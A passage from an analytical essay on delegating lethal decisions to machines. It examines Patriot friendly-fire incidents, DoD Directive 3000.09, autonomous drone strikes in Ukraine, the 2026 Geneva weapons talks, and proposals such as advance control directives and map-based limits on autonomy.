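The main finding of both the Defense Science Board and Hawley is that the operators could formally overrule the computer but had neither the information nor the training to know when they should. The Board described an operating protocol that was "largely automatic" and crews who had learned to trust the software. This protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

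The Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises before the war. It also found that American air defence systems shared far less data than people tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone".

Hawley puts more weight on training. After 1991 the Army staffed Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and trained them less. The remaining training focused on drills, and the Army considered a crew ready if it completed them correctly. The British inquiry similarly found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had practised recognising general types of threat but not false alarms. Operators trained this way can carry out a launch perfectly but be unable to tell that it is a mistake. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

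Better training would not solve everything, because the job itself is difficult. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People find it hard to stay alert when nothing happens for hours. If the computer raises an alarm, they may not work out what is going on before it is too late to act.

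Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. A member of the Army's investigating team later told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened in Iraq. This is Hawley's own account, which naturally favours the paper, but the British and American inquiries independently support the central points about trust and training.

The two American sources differ over the remedy. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. Hawley thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably, and wants operators to be far more expert and more suspicious of the machine. The Board's advice makes sense where operators have time and information to check the computer's classification against. For the F/A-18, a clear display reading "automatic: will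 fire when ready" might have been enough to prevent the shootdown. More operator control would have achieved little where nobody could recognise that a track was false.

Some of the best protection doesn't depend on the operators. The Board also proposed repairing Mode 4 and giving aircraft safe corridors for their return. Planners could have chosen the Tornado's route days before the flight, and the British inquiry noted that they might have chosen a different one if they had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

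By 2017 the Army had changed its training to teach crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, but it had not made the training much longer. In tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

### Nine real missiles

The argument for automatic fire is that a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for operators to discuss what to do. Hawley supports a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once. He warns that operators who trust the machine too little can also cause disaster by restraining it.

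The intercepts in Iraq support this argument to some extent. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Given the fear of chemical warheads, commanders had good reason to want every missile stopped.

Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information objected that the batteries faced no Scuds, only slower missiles that were easier to hit, and could not cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles (*Patriots Hold Your Applause*, 2003). The Board accepted that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had. It replied that they were still somewhat demanding targets, because their range was short and the batteries had to hit them high up while defending large areas. Samson's criticism weakens the claim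 that Patriot could stop any missile, but not the case for automation, since faster missiles leave even less time.

Hawley points out that friendly aircraft accounted for two of the system's eleven engagements, or 18%. The batteries shot down about one in 20,000 of all 41,000 coalition flights. A passenger would care about the second figure, but the first is more useful to an operator looking at an alarm, because it gives the share of engaged targets that turned out to be friendly. If the batteries had faced 900 missiles and made the same two mistakes, that share would have been about 0.2%. The share of mistaken engagements that people should tolerate therefore depends on how many real missiles they expect.

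After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for every shot. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. The restriction did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the batteries would have had to stop, but nobody could have counted on that in advance.

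The first two of the four conditions for delegation hold for a salvo of ballistic missiles, because the decision cannot wait and people cannot make it fast enough. Making no decision would also be worse than delegating it. These conditions hold less clearly for the Tornado. The crew that fired on it had about a minute, and a working data link could have provided most of the information they needed. The Army had a good reason to automate the defence against ballistic missiles, but its crews also came to trust the computer to identify the target.

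### The airliner shot down by USS Vincennes

Keeping the decision with people does not prevent such mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, with its captain's permission to fire, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but US Navy investigators later found from the ship's recorded data that the airliner had been climbing all along.

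In Kuwait, the Patriot battery's computer misclassified the Tornado and the crew accepted the result. The crew of the Vincennes had the correct altitude from their instruments but misread it or failed to use it. Both crews expected an attack and had minutes at most to decide.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, uses both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns as examples. Calling one a machine error and the other a human error would be too simple. Accurate data helps only if the crew can find and understand it in time. A simple warning such as "this aircraft is climbing" would not have required the system to decide whether to fire, but it might have made the Vincennes crew question their assumption. Used this way, automation can leave people more time for judgement without replacing it.

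### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense first issued its policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

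Whether a weapon meets the directive's definition of autonomous depends on what it can do without an operator, even if one is watching. A Patriot battery in automatic mode therefore meets the definition. The directive's term for autonomous weapons that a person can monitor and stop is "operator-supervised".

The policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that the right level depends partly on the time available. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, a phrase that never appears in it. Unless an exemption applies, top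 officials must review and approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment.

One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These weapons may target objects such as missiles, but not people. The exemption removes only the senior review, so the requirements for testing and human judgement still apply. (The directive's rule on lost communications matters mainly for drones.)

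This exemption makes sense on grounds of speed, because an incoming missile is the clearest military case of a decision that people may be too slow to make. Its weak point is the word "supervised". The Patriot crews of 2003 were also supervising their weapons. A system can meet the description if somebody sits at the controls with a stop button, even if that person cannot tell an incoming missile from a friendly aircraft. Hawley makes a similar complaint about an older American requirement for "positive human control" over air defences. Nobody had defined it clearly, and in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

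The exemption also covers weapons aimed at objects, but a computer may misclassify a crewed aircraft as such an object. A reviewer would need to know how often that happens when thousands of friendly aircraft are nearby, but the exemption removes the most senior review at which somebody might ask.

The 2023 revision changed little of this. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it added ethical principles, a flowchart for the review and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it kept the 2012 definition and did not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, and called for transparent reviews and limits on waivers.

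Another revision may be on its way. A June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*; Just Security). The deadline fell around the beginning of September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early October. Congress is working on the subject separately. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported a first step in July.

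The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans in the loop currently initiate actions, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human always remains in the loop for critical decisions. Perhaps the closest comparison is Patriot's two modes, which also differ in whether the human is in the loop or on the loop. The Patriot cases suggest that monitoring will protect people only if the military gives human monitors independent information and enough practice with false alarms.

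### Friendly fire since 2024

American forces have had two notable cases of air-defence friendly fire since then, and neither is clear evidence against automation. In late 2024 an American guided-missile cruiser accidentally shot down a US Navy Super Hornet, according to SlashGear's *This American Fighter Jet Has Never Lost An In-Air Battle*. The outcome resembles the F/A-18 case of 2003, but the cause may have been different. Whether it counts against automation depends on whether the ship's software misclassified the jet or people misread a correct display, as on the Vincennes.

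On 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data also listed the losses as friendly fire.

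Early reports blamed a pilot, not another ground battery as "air defences" might suggest. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account, based on unnamed sources, that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot misidentified the three jets and fired a missile at each. SlashGear reports that analysts thought the visible damage fitted small air-to-air missiles better than large surface-to-air ones.

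If that is right, a person made the final decision to fire three times in a row. But the same account says that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. It does not say whether an operator or a computer made that identification, or whether the F-15Es' IFF was working. An investigation was under way in March, and no final report appears to have been made public by early October.

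## Drones that attack after losing their radio link

The pilot of a small attack drone may be several kilometres away from it, steering by a radio link that also carries the drone's camera picture. Both sides in the war in Ukraine jam these links. A drone that loses its link seconds before impact will probably miss unless an onboard computer can take over the steering.

### Why both armies put target tracking on board

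Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance. Suppose a drone is 5 km from its pilot and 500 m from a jammer of equal power beside the target. The jammer's signal at the drone is (5,000 ÷ 500)² = 100 times as strong as the pilot's. Pilots can change frequency or use a stronger transmitter, but the imbalance grows as the drone approaches the target. The link is therefore most likely to fail on the final approach, when the pilot most needs it.

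A drone flying at 20 m/s takes 15 seconds to cover the last 300 m to its target. In that time, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 150 m. Nobody can correct the drone's course while the link is down, so it will miss if it flies to where the pilot last saw the vehicle.

Software that follows the target in the camera picture needs no radio signal. Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei* describes an earlier generation of AI-guided drones with a limited version of this software. A pilot had to confirm the target in real time, and the computer took over for the last few hundred metres so that jamming could not stop the attack. In 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Major Danylo Polozhukhno, who serves in a Ukrainian drone regiment, says his unit's drones can also lock on to a target, follow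 it and steer themselves over the last metres.

Jamming can also block satellite navigation, so some drones find their way with cameras, much as Perseverance did on Mars. Outlook India (2026) points out that resisting jamming does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon. A drone may fly to an area without help and still need a person to choose what it attacks.

### Holding a target, finding it again and choosing one

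Onboard software can do three jobs after the link fails, and each leaves a different amount of the decision to people.

| Job | What a person has chosen | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a target | This particular object, seconds ago | How to keep it in view and reach it |
| Finding it again | This particular object, some time ago | Whether the object now in view is the same one |
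| Choosing a target unaided | An area and some types of object | Which object to attack |

The software holds a target by looking for the object that the operator marked in each new camera picture and steering towards it. The operator has seen the object and judged that the drone should attack it. The software cannot reconsider that judgement, so if soldiers in a truck surrender or a civilian car pulls up beside them, the drone keeps flying towards the truck. The risk of such a change is fairly small over 15 seconds.

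Smoke, trees or a sharp turn may hide the target, and the software then has to find it again. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s could be anywhere within 150 m of where it was last seen after 15 seconds, and within 600 m after a minute, which makes the search area 16 times larger. If two similar vehicles are also in that area and the software cannot tell the three apart, it has one chance in three of picking the vehicle a person chose, so that person's choice no longer determines what the drone hits.

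A drone that chooses its targets unaided compares everything it sees with the types of object it has learned to recognise. How often it attacks the wrong thing depends heavily on what is in the area. Suppose there are 5 military trucks and 50 civilian vehicles, and the software recognises 90% of the military trucks but mistakes 5% of the civilian vehicles for them. On average, it would pick out 4.5 military trucks and 2.5 civilian vehicles, so more than a third of its targets would be civilian. If there were no civilian vehicles in the area, the same software would make none of these mistakes.

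The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), much like the Pentagon, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human input. A drone that chooses its own target clearly meets this definition, but one that only keeps tracking a target an operator chose does not. A drone that loses the operator's target and finds it again falls somewhere in between, because its software has to identify which object is the same target.

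### How much onboard guidance helps

Onboard guidance very probably raises the share of drones that hit their targets, but reliable public figures are hard to find. 24 Kanal reports that experts say the technology has made Ukrainian drones significantly more effective. It does not name the experts or give a hit rate, so readers cannot check how the improvement was measured.

A single figure could also mislead, because the benefit depends on how often jamming cuts the link:

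hit rate = (1 − j) × h + j × g

Here j is the share of drones that lose their link, h is the hit rate with a working link, and g is the hit rate after the link fails. Take an h of 60%, and suppose that onboard guidance raises g from zero to 50%. If half the drones lose their link, the overall hit rate rises from 30% to 55%. If only a tenth do, it rises from 54% to 59%. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise either result for the same software. (These numbers are illustrative.)

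The drone also has to hit the right object. Nearly every hit will meet that requirement if the drone is holding a target an operator chose, but if it chooses its own targets, a high hit rate could include many attacks on the wrong vehicles.

### The Ukrainian test that became public in June

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without any human control during a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. He told the magazine New Scientist about it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and his claim was reported on 10 June 2026, about two years after the test.

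According to Kokhanovskyy, a military unit sent out ten small four-rotor drones. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode. In this mode they searched an assigned area and attacked whatever the software recognised as a target. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all".

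The evidence for the deaths is indirect. The unit later sent piloted drones over the area, and the Ukrainians concluded from what these showed that the ten drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". No recording of the attack exists, and because this was an active front, something else could have killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not oversee the test, as HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* notes. He also had a commercial interest in the technology. Newspapers in several countries repeated the story, but they all relied on the same interview, so their reports do not independently confirm it.

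Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, later provided some support. He told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea in recent months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* relays his statement and adds that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, but it does not make clear whether Fedorov also said this. It is therefore plausible that a test took place, but the evidence for the deaths is mainly Kokhanovskyy's account.

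Small Wars Journal reports that the drones cut their own radio link rather than losing it to jamming, and that the unit knew before launch that nobody would be able to stop them. If the account is accurate, the software chose whom to attack within an area that people had chosen.

Kokhanovskyy said the mission was a test and that Ukraine never used the method more widely. Ukraine's defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, though Kokhanovskyy said officials and companies were discussing whether to relax the rule. It is unclear whether the ban already applied in 2024. Polozhukhno, who had no part in the test, said his unit always keeps an operator involved.

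Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, argues that human control is still more effective at this stage of the war, as well as more ethical. That may be right, but Ukraine's decision to stop after one test is poor evidence for it, because the ban would explain that decision even if the drones had worked perfectly.

In 2021 a United Nations report suggested that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed any deaths.

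### The July strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing model, and flew in a group of about six.

The New York Times investigated the strike with the help of Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic specialists who had examined the wreckage. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators had directed the drone to this station, and it used AI to select a target by itself in the last stretch. The software had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks. On the way to one, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people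 sheltering below.

The investigators had several kinds of evidence, some of it from other drones of the same type.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently no antenna | No pilot could steer or stop the drone | Whether it chose a target or flew to a fixed point |
| No radio signals from the group | The drones sent no pictures back | Whether they could receive commands |
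| Cameras and an Nvidia computer | The drone could analyse pictures on board | What the software did with them |
| Stored images of the terrain | It could navigate without satellites | How it chose where to strike |
| Code that lists types of object | The software could pick out targets of those types | Which object, if any, it picked on this flight |

The code is the strongest evidence that the software was meant to choose targets. Investigators could read it only because the Russians had not encrypted the computer. The missing antenna shows only that nobody could step in. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that Ukrainian commanders concluded from the computer, the cameras and the lack of an antenna that the drone had guided itself. Without the code, those parts would also fit a drone that flew to a point people had marked on a map.

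Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin modules, which sell for a few hundred dollars. No one outside the Ukrainian side has confirmed any other important detail. Nvidia said it does not sell the modules in Russia and cannot track resales. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone targeted autonomously.

People therefore chose to attack the petrol station, and the software probably had the job of choosing the exact point to hit, but neither chose the apartment building. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, said that "machines are making decisions to strike", but this describes only the last step of the attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous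 targeting. That is a fair description of the type of drone, but it would be misleading if it suggested that a computer had decided to attack a petrol station in a city.

A pilot with a live picture might have steered around the building, so the lack of such a pilot may have contributed to these deaths even if the software recognised its target correctly. But the pilot might then have hit the propane tanks and killed more people.

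Proto Thema's *Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία* reports that the Molniya drones in these attacks had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, so they apparently never had a link to lose to jamming. Defenders cannot jam commands to such drones or detect them by their radio signals. But their makers gave up human control before take-off, when there was plenty of time to ask a person.

The city has since put up about 240 miles of netting against drones. Workers have also propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. The sheets might protect the tanks, but a drone that fails to recognise its target may still explode among people.

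### Attack or abort

A drone that loses its radio link is cut off from its operator, but it does not have to attack. It could break off, circle until the link returns, fly home or come down in a place people chose beforehand. Losing the link meets only one of the four conditions for delegation, that no person can make the decision in time. An attack on an ammunition store can probably wait, but a gun that has just fired may move within minutes.

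The military reply is that if every jammed drone aborts, the enemy can protect any target by jamming the drones sent to attack it. In the example above, where half the drones lose their link, aborting would give up 25 of the 55 hits that 100 drones could make. Many small attack drones carry too little battery power to return, so the drone is often lost even when the attack is aborted. And if the target is a gun that is shelling the drone's own side, soldiers may die because the gun was not destroyed.

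This reply is convincing while the drone keeps its target in view, because a person who could see the target decided to attack it seconds ago, and the computer only carries out that decision. It is less convincing once the drone has lost sight of the target, because the chance of attacking something else grows with every second. A sensible default would be to finish the attack while the target stays in view and abort if it disappears for more than a moment.

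The harm done by aborting an attack is a much weaker reason to let a drone choose its own target than to let it strike one a person has already picked. If the link fails before anyone has picked a target, the drone has no human decision to carry out. Turning back means losing an opportunity, which may be valuable, but the benefit of continuing has to be weighed against the risk of killing people no operator has looked at.

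The case for letting the computer complete an attack is stronger when the target is another drone. Outlook India describes new Ukrainian interceptors against Shahed-type attack drones. An operator selects the incoming drone and orders the attack, which the interceptor then carries out by itself. If it aborts, the attack drone may hit a city, whereas destroying the wrong uncrewed aircraft would probably kill nobody, provided that the interceptor can't mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone.

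Aborting an attack can also cause harm, because an armed drone has to come down somewhere. The Zaporizhzhia drone killed three people without reaching its target. A useful abort would therefore have to disarm the warhead as well as end the attack, and the designers would have to show that this works reliably when the drone is damaged or jammed.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires when communications fail

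The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers lost communications under a general rule rather than a separate clause. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

With the link down, no operator can provide that input, so a drone that cannot stay within its limits must abort the attack. A drone that can still reach the intended target within the intended time and area may continue despite losing the link. The protection the rule gives therefore depends on how narrowly people set the limits. "This truck, within 15 seconds" leaves far less room for error than "any truck in this valley today".

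Under the directive's definitions, drones that only track and steer themselves to a target an operator chose count as semi-autonomous. The operator must choose a specific target, not a general class such as one model of tank. A drone designed to pick new targets when its link fails can act as an autonomous weapon, so it normally needs the senior review, even if its developer calls this an emergency mode.

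It is less clear whether a drone that finds a lost target again counts as semi-autonomous. The directive puts some missiles that lock on only after launch in that category, if crews use them in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets. By the same reasoning, a drone looking for a lost truck might qualify on an empty road but could hardly do so in heavy traffic.

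The Zaporizhzhia drone would also be hard to classify, because its category depends on exactly what its operators chose. It would resemble a semi-autonomous weapon if they had selected that one station and the software only chose where to hit it, but it was autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank it detected. The directive binds only the US military.

The department's definition of "failure" comes closest to an official position on what is lost when a weapon aborts its attack. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", not as "never engaging targets". The department thus accepts some risk of hitting the wrong target in return for weapons that still work under jamming, but it does not specify how much risk.

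Operators must be able to stop an "operator-supervised" weapon even when it has failed. The definition of failure includes communications problems, so a drone that nobody can stop once it is jammed could hardly meet this requirement. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University, argues in Small Wars Journal that the directive's vague standard of "appropriate" human judgement is a particular problem under jamming. He wants the Pentagon to specify when its forces may take people out of the loop. That would be useful, because each programme can now set its own limits and defend them as what the commander intended.

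### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. They disagreed most about lethal autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding treaty to prohibit some of these weapons and restrict others.

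About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaigners blamed Russia most for the obstruction.

Opponents of a new treaty argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Supporters reply that those duties are hard to fulfil if the person who launches a weapon does not know which object it will attack, or when. Mako objects to a total ban because adversaries might ignore it, and prefers international standards for testing and accountability. But adversaries could ignore standards just as easily,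 and violations of either a ban or standards would be hard to prove, because a drone with no link leaves no operator's log or video. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the code, but encryption would have made that much harder.

In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed on a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. Anews reports that the group may also recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol. The mandate does not guarantee a binding protocol. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from big arms-producing countries such as the United States and Russia.

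Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. She acknowledged that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted more. The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

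The new mandate is still stronger than the last one, because it at least commits governments to drafting something. At the previous review conference, in 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Governments agreed only to hold ten days of meetings to "consider proposals" and work out possible measures.

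The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. If Kokhanovskyy's account is correct, the Ukrainian drones of 2024 hunted soldiers, so the ban would cover them. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was looking for propane tanks, so the ban would cover it only if it counted as unpredictable. Otherwise its use would depend on the restrictions, for example whether they allowed such weapons near homes.

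Any binding protocol under the convention will need consensus again, so the states that opposed negotiations in November can block it in 2028. Other governments could write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. In October, according to the ICRC, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a call to negotiate. But a separate treaty would not bind countries that refused to join, and Russia, the United States and Israel probably would refuse, given their present positions.

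## How people decide in advance, compared across the cases

In all seven cases, people set limits of some kind before the machine acted. A treaty would let governments set limits on autonomous weapons before anyone uses them.

| Case | Cause of the time shortage | What the machine chooses | Who fixed the envelope | Default action | Possible override | Who bears the risk | Can an error be undone? |
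|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars landing | Distance | A landing point from a list | NASA's engineers and scientists | Land without terrain matching | None | The spacecraft | No |
| Landers that crashed | Distance (Mars), speed (Moon) | Which height to believe | ESA and its contractors; ispace | Use the radar anyway; ignore the rangefinder | None on Mars, hardly any on the Moon | The spacecraft and its cargo | No |
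| Implanted defibrillators | Speed | Whether and when to pace or shock | The manufacturer, the doctor and the patient | Treat | A magnet, usually after the first shock | The patient | Sometimes, by a later shock |
| Surgical robots | Usually none; distance in remote surgery | Movements within a step | Developers and the surgeon | Stop | The surgeon stops it or takes over | The patient | A movement can, a cut cannot |
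| Software advice | Speed, in emergencies | What to warn of or recommend | Developers and regulators | Care continues as usual | The clinician ignores it | The patient | Yes, until somebody acts on it |
| Patriot batteries | Speed | What an object is; in automatic mode, whether to fire | The Army and the designers | Fire or hold fire, depending on the mode | A veto or an abort, often within a minute | Aircrews, and the people the battery defends | No |
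| Drones without a link | Lost communication | How to reach a target; sometimes which target | Developers and commanders | Attack or break off, depending on the design | None until the link returns | People near the target | No |

Overrides work best where they are least needed. Surgeons and most clinicians have a real veto because they usually have time to use it. When there is very little time, safety depends almost entirely on what people decided beforehand.

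How hard the machine's choice is depends little on why time is short. Perseverance chose where to land from places that people had already judged safe, which limited the harm a poor choice could do. A Patriot battery has to identify an unknown object, and nobody can check its answer in advance.

The people who set the limits rarely face the danger. Among these cases, only the defibrillator patient both helps choose the settings and is affected by them. Aircrews over Iraq and residents of Zaporizhzhia had no say in the rules of the machines that killed them, so their consent cannot help justify delegating the decisions.

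### The advance control directive

People who cannot control a machine during an event may be able to control it beforehand. Devitt applies this idea to the armed forces with the "advance control directive", a document that governs an autonomous system while people cannot intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive, which emerged in the 1970s so that patients could refuse unwanted treatment, such as tube feeding, near the end of life.

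The planning would go roughly as follows:

1. The commander works through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They slow fast events down so that they can examine each decision, and speed slow ones up so that their attention does not drift.
2. They decide what the system may do, under which conditions, and what it must never do. They also consider omissions, such as whether an uncrewed vessel should help a stranded boat if this would reveal its position.
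3. The commander signs the directive. It describes the system and its weaknesses, the permitted missions, the legal duties, the commander's aims and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what.
4. During the mission, the system compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and acts accordingly.
5. When contact resumes, the commander receives a record of what happened and can revise the next directive.

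Someone who signs a decision in advance must also have been told the important facts. A patient's directive carries little weight if the doctors withheld them, and Devitt applies the same standard to commanders. If military staff present only the information that favours using a weapon, the commander has not made a free decision and cannot take full responsibility for it.

Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness takes unexpected turns and even long conversations cannot cover them all. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change its mind. Restricting the machine does make planning easier. But a doctor who finds that a directive does not fit the situation can stop and ask the family, whereas such a machine will carry it out anyway.

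The comparison also fails because patients may refuse treatment of their own bodies, while a commander decides about other people's lives. Devitt replies that commanders risk legal liability and "moral injury", the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. These risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but not a patient's authority to decide. An advance control directive is therefore better understood as a way to make somebody think and leave a record than as a justification for the attack. Devitt claims only that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified at all, it should have a directive that explains why.

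### Limits drawn on a map

One set of rules may not suit a whole flight. Within minutes a drone can pass over a village, friendly troops and empty enemy ground, and rules strict enough for the village would prevent it from doing much anywhere else. Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an article by Michael Carey of the American Society for AI, proposes tying autonomy to place and time. Commanders would divide the map into cells, judge the risk in each, and set a ceiling on autonomy there for a limited period. Each type of drone would also need a certified rating that reflects how reliably it performs a given task. The drone could choose and attack a target by itself only if

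- its rating is high enough for the cell,
- the cell's time window is open, and
- it knows its own position accurately enough.

The drone stores the map and has a clock, so the limits still apply when an enemy jams its radio. If the time window ends, it switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation.

Carey builds on existing practice. Armies already mark areas where their forces may or may not fire. On American warships with the Aegis air-defence system, the commander selects a set of rules for the expected threat instead of approving every intercept. The map would also help investigators ask who classified the cell, what information they used, and whether the drone deserved its rating.

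Accurate positioning is required because a drone's estimate of its position gradually becomes less accurate without satellite navigation. If the error is 2% of the distance flown, the drone may be off by 100 m after 5 km, so it should not attack by itself in a cell that ends 50 m from a hospital.

The time window is harder to get right. A cell without civilians stays that way for certain only as long as nobody could have reached it:

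longest safe window = distance to the nearest civilians ÷ their speed

If the nearest civilians are 3 km from a cell, they could reach it in 33 minutes on foot at 1.5 m/s, or in 3 minutes and 20 seconds by car at 15 m/s. A commander who declares that cell empty for an hour is therefore predicting where people will go. Carey concedes that keeping the map correct as the battle moves is "the real work".

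Carey's precedents include declared minefields, which also confine lethal force to a place that a commander chose. But a mine goes on killing after the people who laid it have left. An expiry time would remove much of that danger if the drone reliably stops attacking when it is reached. Carey goes too far in calling human approval of each attack "effectively dead", while accepting in the same article that nobody can jam the link to a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

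### Asaro's demand for time to deliberate

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that planning cannot replace a decision about the particular attack. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) says that whoever authorises lethal force needs enough time to deliberate, as well as suitable training and information, and must be accountable for the decision. Devitt quotes this requirement at the start of the chapter and tries to meet it by having people deliberate earlier. But Asaro wants a considered human decision about the lives at stake in every use of force, and a directive written in advance can only deal with types of target.

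The law depends on the particulars. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. To judge whether someone is doing so, the International Committee of the Red Cross asks whether the act is likely to do enough harm, whether it causes that harm directly, and whether the person means to support one side against the other. Somebody has to interpret what a particular person is doing and why, and a planner cannot do that before the situation arises.

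Asaro would object even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. In his view, the law requires people to consider the lives their actions may take, and a computer cannot fulfil that duty for them by calculating better. No error rate could therefore refute his position. But if such a machine really did spare civilians, some would die because of the ban.

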